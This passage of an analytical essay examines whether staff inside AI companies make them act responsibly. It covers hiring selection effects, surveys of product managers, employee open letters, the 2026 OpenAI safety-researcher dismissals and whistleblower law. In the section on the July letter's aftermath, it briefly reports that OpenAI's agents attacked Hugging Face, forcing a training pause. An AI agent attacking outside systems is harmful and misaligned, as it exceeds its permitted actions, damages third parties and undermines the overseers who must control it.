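Following each company over time does not solve the problem either. Competition increased between 2016 and 2026, but at the same time the companies became richer, their models more dangerous and their leaders more experienced. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would give only five companies, all competing with one another. With five, a correlation has to exceed .88 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

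The best available test would be a company that changed its leader while its competitors, investors and staff stayed the same. OpenAI came close to this in November 2023. During Altman's absence, the board appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. Shear had said two months earlier that he favoured slowing AI development considerably. Altman returned within three days of the appointment, before Shear had made any decision about training that could show whether a different leader would act differently.

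## Employees inside AI companies: hiring, dissent and ethics work

People who distrust the leaders of AI companies may still trust the staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employ thousands of people, and hundreds of them have publicly expressed concern about how fast AI is advancing. It seems unlikely that so many well-meaning people would together do something most of them consider reckless.

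Kovarik (2025), in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, argues that a company could act irresponsibly even if all its employees are responsible. He imagines a company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no gain if the world survives, and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. For a company that cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, so it prefers a 10% chance of losing everything to a certain loss of 20%, even if every employee would choose the opposite.

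High pay could persuade some employees to go along with the gamble, but Kovarik wants to explain how a company could take it even if all its employees were good people. The company could hire people who sincerely believe the risk is small or are too shy to object, and dismiss anyone who does object. An employee who refuses to help then loses the job to someone who will, so refusing seems pointless unless colleagues and potential replacements refuse too. Kovarik still recommends refusing, because finding a replacement takes time and the new person will probably be less skilled.

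Dividing information between teams could have a similar effect. Suppose recognising a danger requires knowing three separate facts, and a random 20% of a company's 1,000 employees know each fact. Only about eight people would know all three. The company could also promote the people whose work brings in money and give their teams bigger budgets.

Nobody has to plan this, because companies that happen to work this way may outgrow the others. Kovarik's list, which he calls an "existence proof", shows that good employees do not guarantee a good company. It does not describe how any real AI company works, and he allows that what happens inside these companies could even make them more responsible overall.

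### How hiring can bias a company of sincere people

Suppose, using invented numbers, that applicants to an AI company disagree about the chance that its work will cause a catastrophe. Their median estimate is 10%, and the logarithms of their estimates form a bell curve (a log-normal distribution). One standard deviation is a factor of three, so about two-thirds of applicants give estimates between 3.3% and 30%. An estimate of 3% is the median divided by 3.33, which is ln 3.33 / ln 3 = 1.10 standard deviations below the median. About 14% of applicants give lower estimates.

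If the company hires only from this 14%, the median estimate among its employees will be about 2%. These employees may all be honest and careful, so an integrity test would not reveal the bias. A survey would not reveal it either, because each employee would sincerely report a low estimate. Surveying a thousand employees instead of ten would not help, since the company chose them all in the same way.

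A much weaker filter also has a large effect. Suppose the company rejects nobody for their views, but an applicant is twice as likely to join as one whose estimate is three times as high. The median estimate among employees is then about 4.7%, less than half the median among applicants.

The example shows that agreement among employees is weak evidence about the danger unless we know who declined to apply, who was rejected and who left. It doesn't show that the danger is high, because if the true chance is 2%, the company happens to have hired the people who are right. A company founded by people worried about AI could have the opposite bias, with staff who sincerely overestimate the danger.

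### A reply from inside OpenAI

A commenter called leogao, who describes working at OpenAI, replied to Kovarik with guesses about which mechanisms matter there. He thought selective hiring was very real, but mostly described people deciding for themselves whether to work there. He said many people who worry about existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) refuse to join OpenAI, while others join, find the work stressful and leave. He thought the vast majority of his colleagues did not take existential risk from AI seriously.

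He doubted that dividing information made much difference. Teams in a large company fail to talk to each other without anyone planning it, and he did not think secrecy determined whether many people were worried. Rewards seemed more important to him. OpenAI promotes people whose work is obviously useful to it, so safety research gets more support if it also improves the models or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. A researcher who joined to study the dangers of future AI could end up working on today's chatbot without deciding that those dangers mattered less.

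He knew of only one person whom OpenAI could be said to have fired for acting on beliefs about existential risk, and he called that case complicated. He said most of the worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. Another commenter replied that a company that discourages worried applicants and sidelines worried staff has in effect filtered them out, so it has little need to fire anyone.

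These are one employee's impressions of a company that, by his account, had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there. They are still useful because he criticised his employer but also rejected some of the accusations against it. Despite the filter he described, people with grave views of the danger do get hired and some stay, and he seems to be one of them. In July 2026 Leo Gao of OpenAI, apparently the same person, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

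Kovarik warned in the same discussion against looking too hard for hidden filters. If a company has no policy against hiring worried people, a critic can always suggest that interviewers reject them for poor "culture fit", and if that is false, propose a subtler filter. A fair test would record applicants' estimates of the risk before hiring, then check whether the estimates of those who joined and stayed differed from everyone else's.

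### Better than the company that would replace it

Kovarik's argument assumes that employees would like their company to be more cautious but cannot make it change. Another commenter objected that many employees support what their company does because they think a less responsible company would take its place if it went bankrupt. By that reasoning, a risky strategy that keeps the company in business may make the world safer. The commenter thought this was at least as important as the mechanisms on Kovarik's list.

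Employees can reasonably believe that their company is more responsible than the one that would replace it if it failed, and Anthropic's founders started the company on much the same reasoning. But staff at several competing companies seem to believe this, and they cannot all be right. Suppose there are five companies, and if any one failed, one of the other four would take its place. Staff at the least responsible company would then be wrong, because any replacement would be more responsible. Staff at the other four could all be right, but only if each company's replacement would be less responsible.

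The belief is also convenient for employees, because it justifies both their salary and their company's part in the race. An employee who holds it for good reasons should be able to say in advance what the company would have to do to lose their support. Otherwise they can use the same argument to excuse each broken promise, because some competitor will nearly always seem worse.

### Studies of people who work with AI

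*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) studies product managers, who coordinate software teams and help decide what to release. Engineers and ethics specialists often see product managers as the people who can stop a harmful product. The researchers interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs in several countries.

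About 77% of those surveyed said they or their teams lacked a clear idea of what responsible use of AI looked like. In the interviews, some managers at larger companies assumed another team had dealt with the problem. One said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." Bystanders to an emergency can make the same assumption about each other. Another manager said promotions depended heavily on releasing products, which fits leogao's description of OpenAI.

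People whose employers had a policy on AI, or leaders committed to responsible use, were more likely to take precautions. The largest difference was in adversarial testing, in which staff deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The odds of doing it were 14.44 times as high where there was a policy. The increase in probability would be smaller. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, about 43% of people with one would, or just under nine times as many. Smith and colleagues treat odds as probabilities when they describe some practices as up to fourteen times more likely.

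That is still a large difference, but respondents reported both their employers' policies and their own precautions. Someone who cares about safety is more likely to know that a policy exists, and may have chosen an employer that has one. The study did not measure honesty or any other trait, so it cannot show whether character or the employer mattered more. Its clearest result is that precautions employees can take alone were more common than those that need more resources. Protecting private data and asking about a model's limitations were among the most common, reported by 47% and 38% of respondents. Only 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had done adversarial testing. Both usually take a team and a budget, so even well-meaning employees need their employer's support to do them.

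Few of the people surveyed were building the most advanced AI. Only about a fifth worked in information technology, and anyone who used a chatbot at work could qualify. The results are therefore better evidence about ordinary companies that use AI than about OpenAI or Anthropic.

Personal background may also affect who notices a problem. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 people who work in software. Women, people who were not white and disabled people reported ethical concerns more often than others and felt more able to act on them. But 28% of the sample were Black women from poorer regions of the world and 29% were white men from richer ones, so differences between the two groups' countries and employers could explain some of the results.

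*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on bias in AI, draws on published documents and interviews with nine people who design, develop or oversee AI systems. The interviewees described companies that rewarded speed over ethical reflection and rarely enforced ethical standards. Nine interviews can show that such companies exist, but not how common they are. People who work on a biased product also have a reason to blame their employer's priorities rather than their own decisions.

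Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, makes a broader claim with less direct evidence. He uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has formal ethical oversight but it has little effect on decisions. He argues that competition contributed to this at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He relied entirely on public documents and press reports, which he categorised alone.

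Frimpong chose four companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over ethics, so finding both in all four cannot show that one caused the other. He would have needed to compare them with companies under less pressure, or with the same companies before competition increased. He found much less sign of conflict at Microsoft but still counted it as support, arguing that a company with good oversight remains exposed to pressure. That makes it hard to see what evidence could have counted against his theory. The paper is best read as a hypothesis about these companies that fits several of the events at OpenAI.

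### Employee letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that banned criticism and to let staff report dangers anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

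OpenAI had released most former employees from its exit agreements the month before, so the letter cannot have caused that. But one of the signers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had helped expose the agreements by refusing to sign one, even though he expected his refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. That refusal is much stronger evidence of his character than signing a letter. It also shows that one person's refusal can matter when it gives outsiders information they did not have.

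Staff at rival companies have also tried to overcome the coordination problem that Kovarik describes. In 2026, after Anthropic refused the US military's terms, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on the military use of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. They wrote that this strategy could work only if employees did not know where their counterparts stood.

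A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026. Its signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace this progress. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause.

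akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the letter's list of signers made on the first day, includes 1,134 people, 867 of them by name. Signing openly was much safer than in 2024. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included senior executives, among them Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. Employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses, so the letter is poor evidence that staff will oppose their leaders.

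Mowshowitz also quotes Andrew Trask's count of how many people had signed at each company. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so they are approximate and include people who do not work on AI research.

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees, to the nearest hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

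Anthropic's share may be higher because worried people prefer to work there, because its chief executive signed, or because the organisers had more friends there. The low shares elsewhere do not mean that everyone else disagreed, since some people never sign letters and others may have wanted a stronger one. The signers did not threaten to do anything if the government ignored them, whereas the OpenAI staff who brought Altman back in 2023 had threatened to leave.

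### What changed after the July letter

In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed with him. Amodei gave two main reasons, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the legal problems by the law firm Holland & Knight: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Employees had asked for something similar six weeks before his call, but their request was not among the main reasons he gave.

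OpenAI had revealed that attack a week before the letter came out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that the world might have to pace AI development. The attack probably persuaded some employees to sign and also influenced their leaders, so the leaders might have later said much the same things without a letter.

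In a letter that the New York State Assembly published in September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to coordinate a slower pace. That month, shortly before Amodei's essay, an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* describes the two chief executives as echoing the engineer's call, but the timing does not show that the engineer influenced them. The article also reports that some critics thought the executives were trying to impress investors.

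The employees' letter may have had a more modest effect, by making it easier for executives to discuss slowing down without seeming alone. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that by late November OpenAI had published figures on how well its models learned to predict text during training, and had proposed that other companies do the same so that everyone could track the pace of progress. The signers wanted this kind of tool, though OpenAI had also just released two new models.

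Even AI companies that want to slow development together may not be free to do so. Holland & Knight warn that US competition law may treat such an agreement between rivals as an illegal restriction of output. In that case, staff who persuaded their own leaders to slow down would still need help from the government, which the signers had asked for.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that they accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in, and to preserve people's ability to monitor what advanced AI models are doing.

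Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts quoted in *The Indian Express*'s "OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers" (2026), he said OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied.

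OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of clear rules on sensitive information. They said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They also said the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

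Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because a company would make a statement like this whether it had caught employees leaking secrets or wanted to get rid of critics. The researchers have a reason to present a breach of the rules as a matter of conscience, but they may be telling the truth. Both accounts could be partly right if the rules are unclear about what an employee may tell an outside evaluator.

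Three dismissals in a company of about 10,000 people are consistent with leogao's claim that such cases are rare, but even rare dismissals can silence people. If nobody explains which act broke the rules, the remaining employees can't tell which disclosures to avoid, so the safest course is to say less to outsiders about everything. The dismissed researchers said their former colleagues had already become more afraid to speak freely. OpenAI could therefore hear less about its own dangers, even if it had good grounds for the dismissals.

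David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team, had also recently resigned. He told AP that the voluntary safety agreement between the White House and AI companies was "no substitute for hard law". Resigning lets someone speak more freely, but it also removes a worried person from the company. If his successor is less worried, Robinson's decision to act on his principles may make OpenAI less cautious.

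### Legal protection for people who report risks

The signers of the 2024 letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many dangers of AI were not yet illegal. Thiokol's engineers had a similar problem because no launch rule covered the joint's temperature.

California has since closed part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The employees' letter may have helped build support for this, but an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, had included whistleblower protection months before the letter appeared.

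California's protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may have to rely on older laws. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act. It does not clearly cover conversations with private evaluators such as METR, who may understand the danger better than an official would. State laws may also be vulnerable. AP reports that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state regulation of AI.

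Congress has not yet passed a federal equivalent. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* listed whistleblower protection for AI staff among measures that might attract large majorities in both parties. Supporters would need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, or 67 there and 290 in the House to override a veto. If the law let dismissed employees take their case to a government agency or a court, outsiders could examine the kind of evidence OpenAI has kept private.
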